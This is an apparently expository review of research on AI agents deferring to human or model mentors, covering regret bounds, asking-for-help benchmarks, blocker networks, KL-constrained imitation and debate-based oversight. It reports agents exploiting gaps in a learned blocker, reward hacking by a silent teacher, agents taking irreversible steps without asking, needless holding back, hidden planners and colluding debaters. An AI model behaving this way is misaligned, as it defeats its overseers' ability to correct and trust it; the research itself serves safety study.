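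*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies a simpler case in which the agent repeatedly chooses among several options. Each option has a fixed but unknown set of distributions, and an adversary picks one from that set in every round. Kosoy gives an algorithm with a regret bound for certain classes of hypotheses, and proves for some special cases that regret cannot fall below a certain level. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports experiments in which infra-Bayesian agents had an advantage over ordinary reinforcement learners.

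One participant in the 2021 debate expected infra-Bayesian hypotheses to describe only the parts of reality that an agent has the computing power to model. This is a promising approach to the grain-of-truth problem. A trading program could predict the weather in detail but make no predictions about its rival's bids. It would lose some profit by preparing for the worst bids, but it wouldn't need to simulate its rival.

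The regret bounds don't yet amount to a safety theorem for deferring agents. They involve no mentor, and they concern repeated decisions in which a mistake in one round doesn't remove options in the next, so they don't cover traps. They also require at least one hypothesis in the class to be true. If every hypothesis leaves water demand open but assumes the pipe can't break, the agent will still burst the pipe. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true, but it guarantees almost nothing. Applying it only to unprecedented situations would make the agent avoid novelty, as the earlier designs did, with the same drawbacks.

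Ebtekar and Cohen prefer to avoid sets of distributions. They argue that a universal prior already lets an agent act sensibly in situations it has learned no model for, while still using ordinary Bayesian reasoning.

### Slower updating and tests of fit

A simpler remedy is tempered updating, in which the agent raises each probability in Bayes' rule to a power η between 0 and 1 so that every observation counts for less. With η = 0.1, 50 heads and 50 tails leave the odds at about 2 to 1 instead of 800 to 1. The agent keeps both coin models at β = 0.99 and still declines the bets.

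But this only delays the problem, because the odds again reach about 800 to 1 after 1,000 tosses. Making η shrink over time could keep the agent uncertain forever, but it would also prevent the agent from settling on a true hypothesis. Under suitable conditions, tempering makes the posterior settle on the best approximation in the class, which for the coin is the same 0.4 model that causes the problem.

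Theorem 11 still holds under tempering when the true world is in the hypothesis class. The true world and its ruinous copy still make the same predictions, so the ratio of their posteriors stays fixed. The expected inverse of the true world's posterior stays level or falls, so the lower bound on that posterior is at least as strong as without tempering.

The agent could also test whether *any* of its hypotheses fits the data. Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with each other, so it can make an agent almost certain of a model that fits badly. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the agent strongly favors the 0.4 model, even though the chance of at least 500 heads under that model is only about one in ten billion. An agent that checked this would know something was wrong and could ask its mentor.

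One such test adds a rival predictor, which predicts heads with a probability close to the share of heads so far. The agent sounds an alarm if the rival ever gives the whole record more than 100 times the probability that the agent's best hypothesis does. If the true world is in the class, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% over the agent's whole lifetime, by the same inequality that supports Theorem 11.

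However, the alarm comes late. With equal numbers of heads and tails, the odds in favour of the 0.4 model pass 99 to 1 after about 70 tosses, but the rival's lead reaches 100 only after about 360. For nearly 300 tosses, the agent is confident in a wrong model and hasn't detected the misfit. Over a long enough period, the test also becomes too strict. If a coin lands heads 50.1% of the time, ten million tosses would give overwhelming evidence against a model that predicts 50%, even though the error is probably harmless. An agent that asked for help whenever its hypotheses were slightly wrong would eventually ask all the time.

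More fundamentally, these tests can detect an error only after it has affected the agent's observations. A harmful hypothesis can predict perfectly, and so pass every test, until the crucial moment. In the water main example, the world-models may fit every pressure reading until the pipe bursts, so the tests would not reveal the error in time to prevent the burst.

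## Agents that do not notice they should ask

The agents in the theorems calculate their uncertainty exactly, by comparing world-models. A trained neural network usually has no list of world-models to compare, so engineers who want it to defer must find a signal that stands in for uncertainty, such as how evenly the network spreads probability over its options. If that signal doesn't change in a dangerous situation, the agent acts without asking its mentor.

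An agent that defers to a mentor may ask when it would have managed alone, or stay silent when it needed help. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives a standard rule for balancing these errors: the agent should ask when its own expected loss exceeds the mentor's expected loss plus the loss from asking. Suppose the worst outcome is a loss of 1, the mentor's expected loss is 0.01, and asking adds a loss of 0.02. Asking then raises the expected loss by 0.03 if the agent would certainly have succeeded alone, and lowers it by 0.97 if the agent would certainly have caused the worst outcome.

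Needless questions wear down the mentor's attention, but the mentor knows about them, whereas nobody learns of a missed question until the damage appears. According to the same paper, asking is most useful before an irreversible step, because there is less left to save afterwards. The rule also relies on the agent's estimate of its own loss, and that estimate is least reliable in unfamiliar situations.

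### A game with a misplaced coin

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a video game called CoinRun. The agent runs and jumps through a level, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and 0 otherwise. During training, the coin was always at the far right. In the test, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent jumped over it and kept running to the right.

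This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not in use. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines the conditions for it using the share of levels where the two goals call for different behavior. The main worry is a share close to 0 in training and close to 1 in use, because training then gives the agent almost no evidence that it has learned the wrong goal.

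The mentor was a second agent that Trinh and colleagues had trained on the test version of the game. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose the first agent's next action. They compared five signals for deciding when to ask, all based on the probabilities or raw scores that the first agent's network gave to its possible actions. One signal was the probability of the most likely action. They ran each method on 1,000 levels.

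All five methods beat the agent that never asked, even when they asked very rarely, and none was significantly better than the others. However, the agent mostly asked when it reached the right-hand wall, where the coin had been in training. By then it had already passed the coin, where it had rarely asked.

The agent may have gone wrong because it was, overall, about as confident in the changed game as in the one it had mastered. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds from training, so that a threshold at the 20th percentile made the agent ask whenever its confidence was lower than on 80% of its training steps. With that threshold, the agent asked on about 20% of steps in the changed game, and the other thresholds also produced requests at rates close to their percentiles.

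Trinh and colleagues next tried a detector called Deep SVDD, which learns what normal observations look like and gives a high score to anything far from them. It is a practical substitute for the exact distances between situations that Plaut and colleagues assume in their theorems. The detector was barely better than the five earlier signals when applied to the raw image, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. It did clearly better when applied to the network's internal features, but its requests had no detectable connection to the coin.

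Asking at random did about as well as the detector and significantly better than the five signals. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests helped because they came early. An agent that has a 10% chance of asking at each step and takes 20 steps to reach the coin has an 88% chance of asking at least once on the way. Like random requests, the Golden Handcuffs agent's scheduled rollouts have the advantage of not depending on the agent noticing anything. But random requests suit a game in which the mentor can help at many points. If one particular step is fatal, an agent that asks 10% of the time will take that step without asking 90% of the time.

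To find out how much better an asking rule could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two rules directly on the test version. This method is impractical because designers rarely have access to the conditions an agent will meet. Both rules did far better than random asking, and better than leaving the mentor in charge throughout. The rule that saw the raw image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule that saw only the first agent's internal features asked less often when the coin was present (6.1% of steps) than when it was absent (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often happened to be.

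Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features don't represent the coin. Running right always worked in ordinary training, so the network could succeed without representing it. A rule that reads only those features therefore can't detect that the coin has moved. The same problem arises when an agent's hypotheses leave out the actual world.

This early result comes from a workshop paper about one game, with a program as the mentor. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2024), a research centre in Berkeley, announced it, saying that asking for help "mostly" works but that the current methods have substantial weaknesses.

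### Nineteen environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), by the same four researchers, extends this work. It appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* as *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). The preprint reports results for 19 environments: three grid mazes, eleven video games and five tasks for a robot arm. In each, an agent that has mastered the training tasks faces altered ones, such as a larger maze or blocks of different colours. The mentors are again programs, and at every step a rule decides whether the agent or a mentor acts.

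The designers have to choose this rule without access to the mentor or the altered tasks. Danesh and colleagues therefore compare rules on the training tasks, using a deliberately undertrained copy of the agent in place of the agent and the fully trained agent in place of the mentor. They score each rule by the reward it earns minus a penalty for each request, combined over a range of penalties. They then test the rule with the best score.

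Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 individual rules. Methods that used the rehearsal came first in 14 of the 19 environments, but no single method came first in more than three. Random asking again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Signals based on the agent's confidence did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments.

The best practical rule often scored far below a near-ideal one, a neural network trained on the altered tasks with the mentor present. To locate the weakness, Danesh and colleagues replaced one part of their method at a time. Choosing among the existing candidate rules with perfect knowledge of their test scores helped little, except in two games, including CoinRun. Replacing the candidates with those from the near-ideal method improved results substantially in 10 of the 19 environments.

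They infer that rules of the form "ask when confidence falls below a threshold" are too simple. That is plausible, but the ideal method's candidates were more complex and had also learned from the altered tasks, so the comparison can't show how much a more complex rule would gain without that information. The near-ideal rules also did better in 15 environments when given the raw observations than when given only the agent's internal signals, which fits the earlier finding about the coin.

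Danesh and colleagues left out environments where they couldn't build a realistic rehearsal, so the 19 may make the approach look better than it is. The rehearsal also requires the designers to know how badly the agent will do on the altered tasks, and in a new situation they may not.

### Language models that can ask a person

An agent built on a language model can ask a person questions in words. In most tests of such agents, the agent asks for a missing fact or for approval but keeps control of the task, so the tests cover clarification or permission rather than deferral. They still measure whether the agent notices that it should stop and ask.

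*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks with simulated tools. The tasks in each pair differed in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and refuse or ask in the other, for instance because two records contradicted each other. A model had to handle both tasks correctly to get a pair right, so an agent that always acted or always refused would score zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and 13 of the 17 models got fewer than half.

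Like the CoinRun agent at the wall, some agents noticed the problem too late, and asked or refused only after doing the damage. An agent told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one would cancel the flight, discover that no suitable seat existed, and then report the problem, leaving the user with no flight.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction and a proposed action. The models could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Three computer science students labelled the same scenarios, and the table compares the models' choices with the students' majority label.

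| Model | Acted where the students would not | Held back where the students would act |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.3% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 38.5% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 43.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.3% | 23.5% |
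| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

The models differed much more in how often they failed to ask than in how often they held back needlessly. The students' judgments are only a rough standard, because the students agreed with each other moderately. They were unanimous on 79 scenarios and split two to one on another 70.

These figures probably overstate how often the models would ask in real use. Pochampally gave the models 48 of the scenarios again as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. The models could always ask, but every one did so less often than when it had judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the most cautious in the table, asked in 47.5% of cases in the first test and 4.2% in the second. However, Pochampally also hid the proposed action and left out any mention of permission in the second test, so it is unclear which change caused the drop.

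An earlier paper, *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025), found a similar gap between knowing about outright dangers and avoiding them. In its 328 test cases, models recognised a risk described in general terms more than 98% of the time. They identified the same kind of risk in a concrete situation 60.3% to 88.4% of the time, and avoided it when carrying out the task only 4.8% to 25.6% of the time.

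None of this suggests that stronger models will reliably be better at asking. Liu and colleagues found that the ability to hold back was largely independent of the ability to complete tasks, and according to the 2025 paper, larger models alone probably would not close the gap it reports. In Pochampally's table, GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better than the smaller GPT-OSS model, but the lightweight Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite missed the fewest questions. If agents get better at completing tasks but not at stopping, they will be able to take more irreversible actions without being better at recognising when they shouldn't.

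Models also differ in how much clarification they ask for. In *LHAW* (2026), which tests long tasks with missing details, GPT-5.2 asked for more than it needed in 38% of the trials where it asked anything, while the Gemini models asked for too little in 31% of theirs. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification would raise the success rate on tasks with unclear goals by about 15 percentage points, but the gain varied enough between the software frameworks around the model to change how the frameworks ranked.

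An agent can also notice a gap and not ask about it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes between agents that ask, agents that state an assumption and proceed, and agents that show no sign of noticing. Stating an assumption lets the user correct a research report, but it is little help once the agent has deleted a file.

### What instructions and training change

Clear rules help a great deal. When Pochampally gave three of the models a written policy that settled each case, their accuracy, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask, was 97.3% to 100%. But a written policy settles only the cases its writers foresaw. A looser instruction can also help. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested 12 models in 144 high-stakes scenarios and found that telling agents to quit when appropriate made them substantially safer.

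Instructing a model to ask for clarification also does little to improve its questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted to clarify either asked about everything or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They trained a model with two rewards. One depends on whether the model's decision to ask matches a label marking the query as ambiguous or not. The other is the increase in the log-probability that a separate, fixed model gives to the correct answer once it has the user's reply. If a reply raises that probability from 10% to 60%, the reward is ln 6, or about 1.8. The trained model, with 7 billion parameters, beat the strongest competing method, which used a larger model, on three question-answering benchmarks.

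An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) judged correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, the best result among the methods compared. It asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and answered the rest without asking. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to clarify software tasks. The model matched GPT-5's performance with 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1, and the paper found that asking more questions often brought no benefit or made results worse.

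So training can make agents ask more often and more usefully about the kinds of gap it covers. But Li and colleagues' method needs a label for each ambiguous query, and people can only label ambiguities they have already noticed. As with the misplaced coin, an agent may not notice that it should ask about a danger nobody thought to put in the training data.

### Training an adversary to imagine the worst

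Cohen's *Safety cases for Pessimism* proposes a way to apply the 2020 design's worst-case reasoning to trained networks. One network, the Adversary, learns a world-model from the agent's experience. It is trained to give the agent as little reward as possible while still predicting the recorded observations and rewards nearly as well as the best available model. The agent then trains inside this world-model, and the cycle repeats as new data arrive.

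The designers control pessimism by choosing how much worse the Adversary's predictions may be than the best model's. Suppose they score each world-model by its total prediction error plus 0.69 for each bit of its description, and the best model scores 5,000. A ruinous copy of that model takes 30 more bits to describe, so it scores about 5,021. The Adversary can use this copy if the allowed margin is 25, but not if it is 10. The margin therefore controls pessimism, as β does.

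Cohen's main example is lying. The designers supply data in which lies always led to minimal reward. In the most likely world-model, it might be that only lies a human can recognise are punished. But a model in which every lie is punished fits the same data, and the Adversary has a reason to choose it. The agent can try out subtle lies in that world and learn that they fail. Cohen argues that this removes the usual problem of unfamiliar situations, because the agent has already practised novel actions in the invented world.

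The post reports no experiment with this algorithm. It cites theoretical and empirical research in which pessimism made agents more robust to changed conditions, but that research supports the general idea rather than this way of training an Adversary.

In CoinRun, "reward comes from the coin" and "reward comes from the wall" fit the training data equally well. An Adversary could invent levels where the coin is in the middle and running past it earns nothing, and an agent trained on them would learn that the coin matters. The proposal's main weakness is that the Adversary can do this only if its network represents the coin separately from the wall. If it learns from the same data as the agent, with the same kind of network, it may also fail to distinguish the two.

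The Adversary does have one advantage, because it must predict observations as well as rewards. The coin appears in some of the training images, so ignoring it reduces accuracy. But the coin takes up few pixels, so the reduction is small, and a generous margin would let the Adversary ignore the coin altogether.

The Adversary's search can also fail. The theorem takes the exact minimum over every world-model the agent keeps, but a trained Adversary finds only what it has learned to find. Suppose an agent considers 10,000 harmful plans and the Adversary overlooks the harm in one of every thousand. Ten harmful plans then look safe, and if one of them promises more reward than honest work, the agent will choose it without asking anyone. A more capable agent considers more plans and so finds more harmful ones that the Adversary misses, unless the Adversary improves at least as fast.

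## Strengthening the mentor or replacing it with a model

Designers who doubt that a human mentor can keep up with the agent could replace the mentor with a model or have another AI help the mentor. A model doesn't tire, so it can answer a million queries as carefully as the first ten. An AI helper might explain a situation that the mentor would otherwise misread. Both options require less of people than the theorems do, but they add a new requirement for the model.

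### A model trained on a human's vetoes

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested an early form of replacement called Human Intervention RL. During training, a person checks each of the agent's actions before it takes effect. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent gets a penalty instead of its reward. The system records each situation, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it. A second network, the Blocker, learns from this record to predict which actions the person would block. Once it predicts this well on examples held back from its training, it permanently replaces the person.

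Replacing the person with the Blocker removes the errors caused by fatigue and limited human time. But the Blocker must recognise every catastrophic action, including kinds that the agent discovers after the person has left. Ebtekar and Cohen require less of their mentors, who need to know only one safe action.

Saunders and colleagues tried the scheme on three Atari games, with about four and a half hours of human oversight. They chose catastrophes that an overseer can avert at the last moment without any skill at the game. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own defensive barriers. The agents caused no catastrophes in either game and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, oversight reduced deaths from one every 200 frames to one every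 10,000 but did not eliminate them.

An earlier Blocker had failed at Road Runner, where an agent can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level than by playing the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's training data, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20. The agent had found the gap by random trial, and a more capable agent would probably find such gaps sooner.

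The human labour needed to train a Blocker also grows quickly as agents become more careful, because a more careful agent supplies fewer examples of what to block. Saunders and colleagues estimate this labour as the time per observation, multiplied by the number of observations per attempted catastrophe and the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. An agent that already avoided most catastrophes might attempt one only every 100,000 observations, and the same training would take about 110 days of continuous work.

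The designers also could not switch the Blocker off after training. An agent that received large penalties but was not blocked kept causing catastrophes, apparently because its network kept forgetting what it had learned. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

Later robot systems have mostly left people to watch and step in. *UniIntervene++* (2026) transfers much of that work to an intervention agent, which trains alongside the robot's policy and learns when to take over, what to do and when to hand control back. Because the two learn together, the agent's knowledge is not fixed before the robot has finished learning. The backstop is still a human, so the design depends on a person noticing when both the agent and the policy are wrong.

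### Staying close to a prediction of the mentor

Instead of blocking individual actions, designers can require the agent's whole policy to stay close to the mentor's. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single choice, it is

KL(π‖β) = Σ_a π(a) · ln(π(a)/β(a)),

where π is the agent's policy, β is the base policy it should stay near, and a ranges over the actions. It equals the average evidence, in nats, that an observer who watched π act would gain for π over β. If the base policy takes an action once in 1,000 times, an agent that always takes it pays ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. An action the base policy never takes has an infinite price, so any finite budget excludes it. If the base policy were the mentor's own, a tight budget would be a real safeguard.

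Designers don't have the mentor's policy, though, only a model that has learned to predict it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this substitution can remove the safeguard. Suppose a mentor would never open a certain gas valve, but a model that otherwise imitates the mentor well gives that action a 1% probability because it hasn't seen enough to exclude it. An agent that copies the model, opening the valve 1% of the time, has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the mentor. An agent that opens the valve every time has a divergence of 4.6 nats from the model.

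Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator whose hypotheses include every program that could be producing the human's actions. Once an event that a short program can recognise happens for the first time, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while staying close to the imitator. Over the agent's lifetime, this policy diverges from the imitator by a total of at most about as many bits as the combined length of the programs that recognise the event, define the reward and search for a good plan, plus one further term. The bound holds however safely the humans in the training data behaved.

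The proof resembles the one for the ruinous copy. For every hypothesis about the human, another makes the same predictions until the event and then predicts that the human will take reward-maximising actions. No evidence before the event can separate the two, so the second hypothesis keeps its initial share of the probability. A hypothesis that no evidence could refute made the agent cautious in the 2020 design, but a similar one here allows the agent to do what no human would.

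If the twin needs 30 extra bits, the imitator gives it about a billionth of the original's probability. An agent that switches to maximising reward incurs this penalty of 30 bits, or about 21 nats, only once. Averaged over the next million actions, the penalty is about 0.00002 nats per action, so a designer who checked only the average would see almost no departure from human behaviour.

The further term is the length of a program that computes the agent's target value multiplied by the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. Cohen and colleagues admit that this term is harder to interpret. The target can be any value below the maximum, so one can choose a target that makes this product simple, though that may reduce the reward.

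More training data hardly helps. It can only raise the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. Using total variation distance to measure closeness to the base policy works worse. Under that constraint, the only actions the agent takes more often than the base policy are ones that maximise reward, even if the base policy is the mentor's own.

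### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model. Their agent played a teacher in a conversation, and the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a model that only predicts text, wrote the student's lines. A small program scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. The agent could diverge from the base model by at most either 10 or 20 nats in total over a 256-token conversation.

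With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, and empty turns are so short that many fit into one conversation. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing it used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it shifted toward the same behavior but kept the student silent less reliably.

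A budget of 10 nats lets the agent make certain an outcome that the base model gives a probability of one in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly says nothing after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." So the agent was probably further from real teachers than from the model of them, as the theory predicts. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silences were about as frequent as in shorter ones with 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

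GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, then compared pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it preferred the less optimised teacher.

| Comparison | Less optimised teacher "better" | Less optimised teacher "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

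The experiment covers only part of the argument, and a silent teacher is not a catastrophe. In the theorem, the agent's policy is simple because it maximises reward, whereas silence is simple for unrelated reasons. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too weak to test the theorem directly. They ran only three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had not learned to get much reward. The experiment does show that an agent can use a small budget to push a predictive model into behaviour that probably almost never appeared in its training data.

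### A predictor that asks when uncertain

To remedy this, Cohen and colleagues use the cautious imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* as the base policy. Suppose three equally probable hypotheses about the demonstrator put the probability of opening the gas valve at 0, 0.01 and 0.02. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages these to 0.01, so a budget of 4.6 nats is enough for the agent to open the valve. The cautious imitator takes the minimum, 0, so no finite budget allows the agent to open it.

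If the true demonstrator is among the remaining hypotheses, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. The agent therefore diverges from the imitator at least as much as it does from the demonstrator, so any policy within the divergence budget for the imitator is also within it for the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

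This closes the gap between the mentor and the model of the mentor, but it relies on realizability and requires a human again. When the hypotheses disagree, the imitator's probabilities may sum to much less than 1, and there may be no policy that fits the budget. The agent should then decline to act and ask a person. If it asks because the situation is new to everyone, that person may be no better prepared than the grid operator.

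Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently. Training several models and using the lowest probability any of them gives might be a start, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. They also expect the constraint to limit how far the agent can surpass people.

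### Whether an imitator would be a safe mentor

A model could also serve as the mentor, with no reward-maximiser exploiting its probabilities. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), argue that an advanced model trained only to imitate people would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. Training pushes the model to imitate people well, and taking control and then letting humanity die out would be a very poor imitation.

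This fits the theorem about the agent that stays close to an imitator. With a twin that needs 30 extra bits, the imitator starts maximising reward on only about one in a billion such occasions. The danger comes from an agent that seeks out this rare behaviour and makes it certain to happen.

Cohen and Hutter answer six counterarguments, three of which seem most relevant to a mentor. One is David Krueger's 2019 suggestion that "achieve this goal optimally" is often simpler than "achieve it as a human would", so the imitator may learn to pursue the goal optimally. Cohen and Hutter reply that a good predictor has to explain all its data, and that even the most thorough human behaviour looks nothing like seizing control of the world to make sure of a result.

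Hubinger and colleagues argue that the network might come to contain a planner with its own goal, which imitates well during training and pursues that goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter think such a planner would have little reason to represent a world that continues beyond the current calculation. They also reply that the planner's only useful job during training would be to approve the output of whatever part does the imitating. A constant "yes" would do that job equally well, so further training should gradually remove the planner. They concede that this second reply is not conclusive, because it depends on how engineers build the network.

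Their third reply concerns the earlier worry about beings in another universe who simulate important decisions to mislead a predictor. If those beings choose which world to imitate from some distribution, a hypothesis that draws a world directly from the same distribution is simpler, because it leaves the beings out. Both hypotheses must also specify where in that world the data come from, so the hypothesis with the beings has no advantage in that respect. If this is right, the harmful hypotheses have less weight relative to the true one than the critics feared.

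None of these replies addresses a weakness in the basic argument. No human has ever been *able* to take control of humanity, so history shows little about what people would do if they could. Matthew Barnett points this out in the discussion under Vasco Grilo's forum post *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2024), which shared the paper. Barnett agrees that imitators are probably safe, but mainly because he doubts they will be that powerful. Grilo replies that people usually gain power gradually and that few want to keep accumulating it beyond a certain point. Geoffrey Miller adds that some people do want human extinction, so safety depends on whom the model imitates.

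Barnett's objection matters less for a mentor than for an imitator in charge of the world, because a mentor acts only when the agent asks. The main problem is that avoiding extinction is a low standard. A perfect copy of the grid operator would never exterminate humanity, but faced with the fault, it would have the same three dangerous options, know no more than the operator, and repeat the operator's systematic mistakes. Its only advantages would be speed, stamina and availability. These matter for the Golden Handcuffs agent, whose schedule calls for more mentor steps than a person could easily supply.

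A model that copies the operator imperfectly adds its own errors. Suppose it departs from the operator's policy once in 100,000 decisions, and one departure in 100 is catastrophic. Over a million decisions, it has about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that the operator would have avoided. That chance would be higher if the model departed more often in unfamiliar situations, which is when the agent consults it. The model must therefore be most accurate where it has the least data. If engineers add another kind of training so that the model can learn on the job or outperform the operator, the argument from imitation no longer applies to it.

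### Helping the mentor through debate

The alternative is to leave the decision with the human and use AI to supply the competence they lack. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides between them. In critique, a model points out flaws in a proposed answer without having to defend another answer.

Debate is attractive because checking one step of an argument is easier than finding the whole argument. Suppose a calculation has a million steps and one debater gives a false result. The other can ask for the value halfway through, challenge the half that contains the error, and repeat. After 20 challenges only one step is left, and the judge can check it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes the formal result that, with optimal play, debate can settle any question in the class PSPACE, even if the judge can do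 only polynomial-time calculations. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

With debate, the mentor would not need to know a safe action unaided, only to recognise which side has the better case. This assumes that the debaters really oppose each other and that the truth is easier to defend to this mentor than a falsehood. An operator with a failing grid would also need the debate to end within minutes, and a claim like "cutting off this region is safest" is harder to divide into checkable steps than a calculation.

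*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) explains that experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues unopposed for an answer chosen at random. An operator who relies on one AI's account of the grid is in the same position as the judge in consultancy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate led human judges, but not weaker AI judges, to correct their judgements. This suggests some caution about the many experiments that use a weak model to stand in for a human, because the two may respond to debate differently.

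The debaters were the same throughout that experiment, so the capability gap varied only with the judge. The paper also notes that a real gap would cover reasoning, creativity and knowledge together. Hiding a text from the judge reproduces only a small part of that gap.

Even when debate helps, it may not be the best format for a weak judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two AI consultants work through their disagreement step by step and try to reach a consensus. With GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 as the consultants, the weakest judge did 6.3% better with this procedure than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The paper suggests that weak judges struggle to decide between sophisticated opposing arguments. A cooperative format might therefore be better for a mentor far less capable than the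 agent, but it gives up the protection of an opponent, since consultants who share a mistake have no disagreement about it to resolve.

Debate may also help people score an agent's work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares the quality of the reward labels a weaker judge gives a stronger model's answers after debate, after consultancy, and after seeing the answer alone, and reports that debate helps weak judges. This matters when the mentor also supplies the reward, because the agent might otherwise learn to win approval with convincing errors.

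### What happens as the gap widens

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) measured how the success of oversight depends on the capability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees. It expresses capability as an Elo rating, the scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means the stronger player should win about ten games in eleven. In its debate experiments, the judge played the overseer and the debaters played the systems trying to mislead it. The paper also tested oversight in three other games, including one about finding backdoors in code.

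The paper then modelled nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which supervises the next, and so on. For a gap of 400 points, it estimates a success rate of 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other games. The rates fall further for stronger systems. Similarly, *The Oversight Game* cites earlier findings that weak language models can judge stronger ones in some conditions but fail when the gap is too large.

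These are estimates from fitted curves and simple games, so the exact figures probably won't carry over to real supervision. The decline is still a problem for the theorems, because they assume a mentor who almost never causes a catastrophe, and even the figure for debate is close to 50%.

### Whether the helper needs a mentor too

Both approaches lead to a regress. A helper can tell the operator how dangerous each of the three options is only if it understands the grid as the agent now runs it. That would make it roughly as capable as the agent, at least on this subject. The operator can't check such a helper's reports, and anyone who could certify the helper could perhaps have supervised the agent directly.

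Nested oversight is meant to escape the regress by taking small steps. *Recursive reward modelling*, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes, is a similar approach to training that uses models of human preferences to help train successively more capable ones. Small steps make each judgement easier but add more places where oversight can fail. If each link works 95% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of five links works 77% of the time and a chain of 20 works 36% of the time. *Scaling Laws* also warns that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of opposing each other. Two copies of the same model might even fail together without colluding, because they share the same blind spots.

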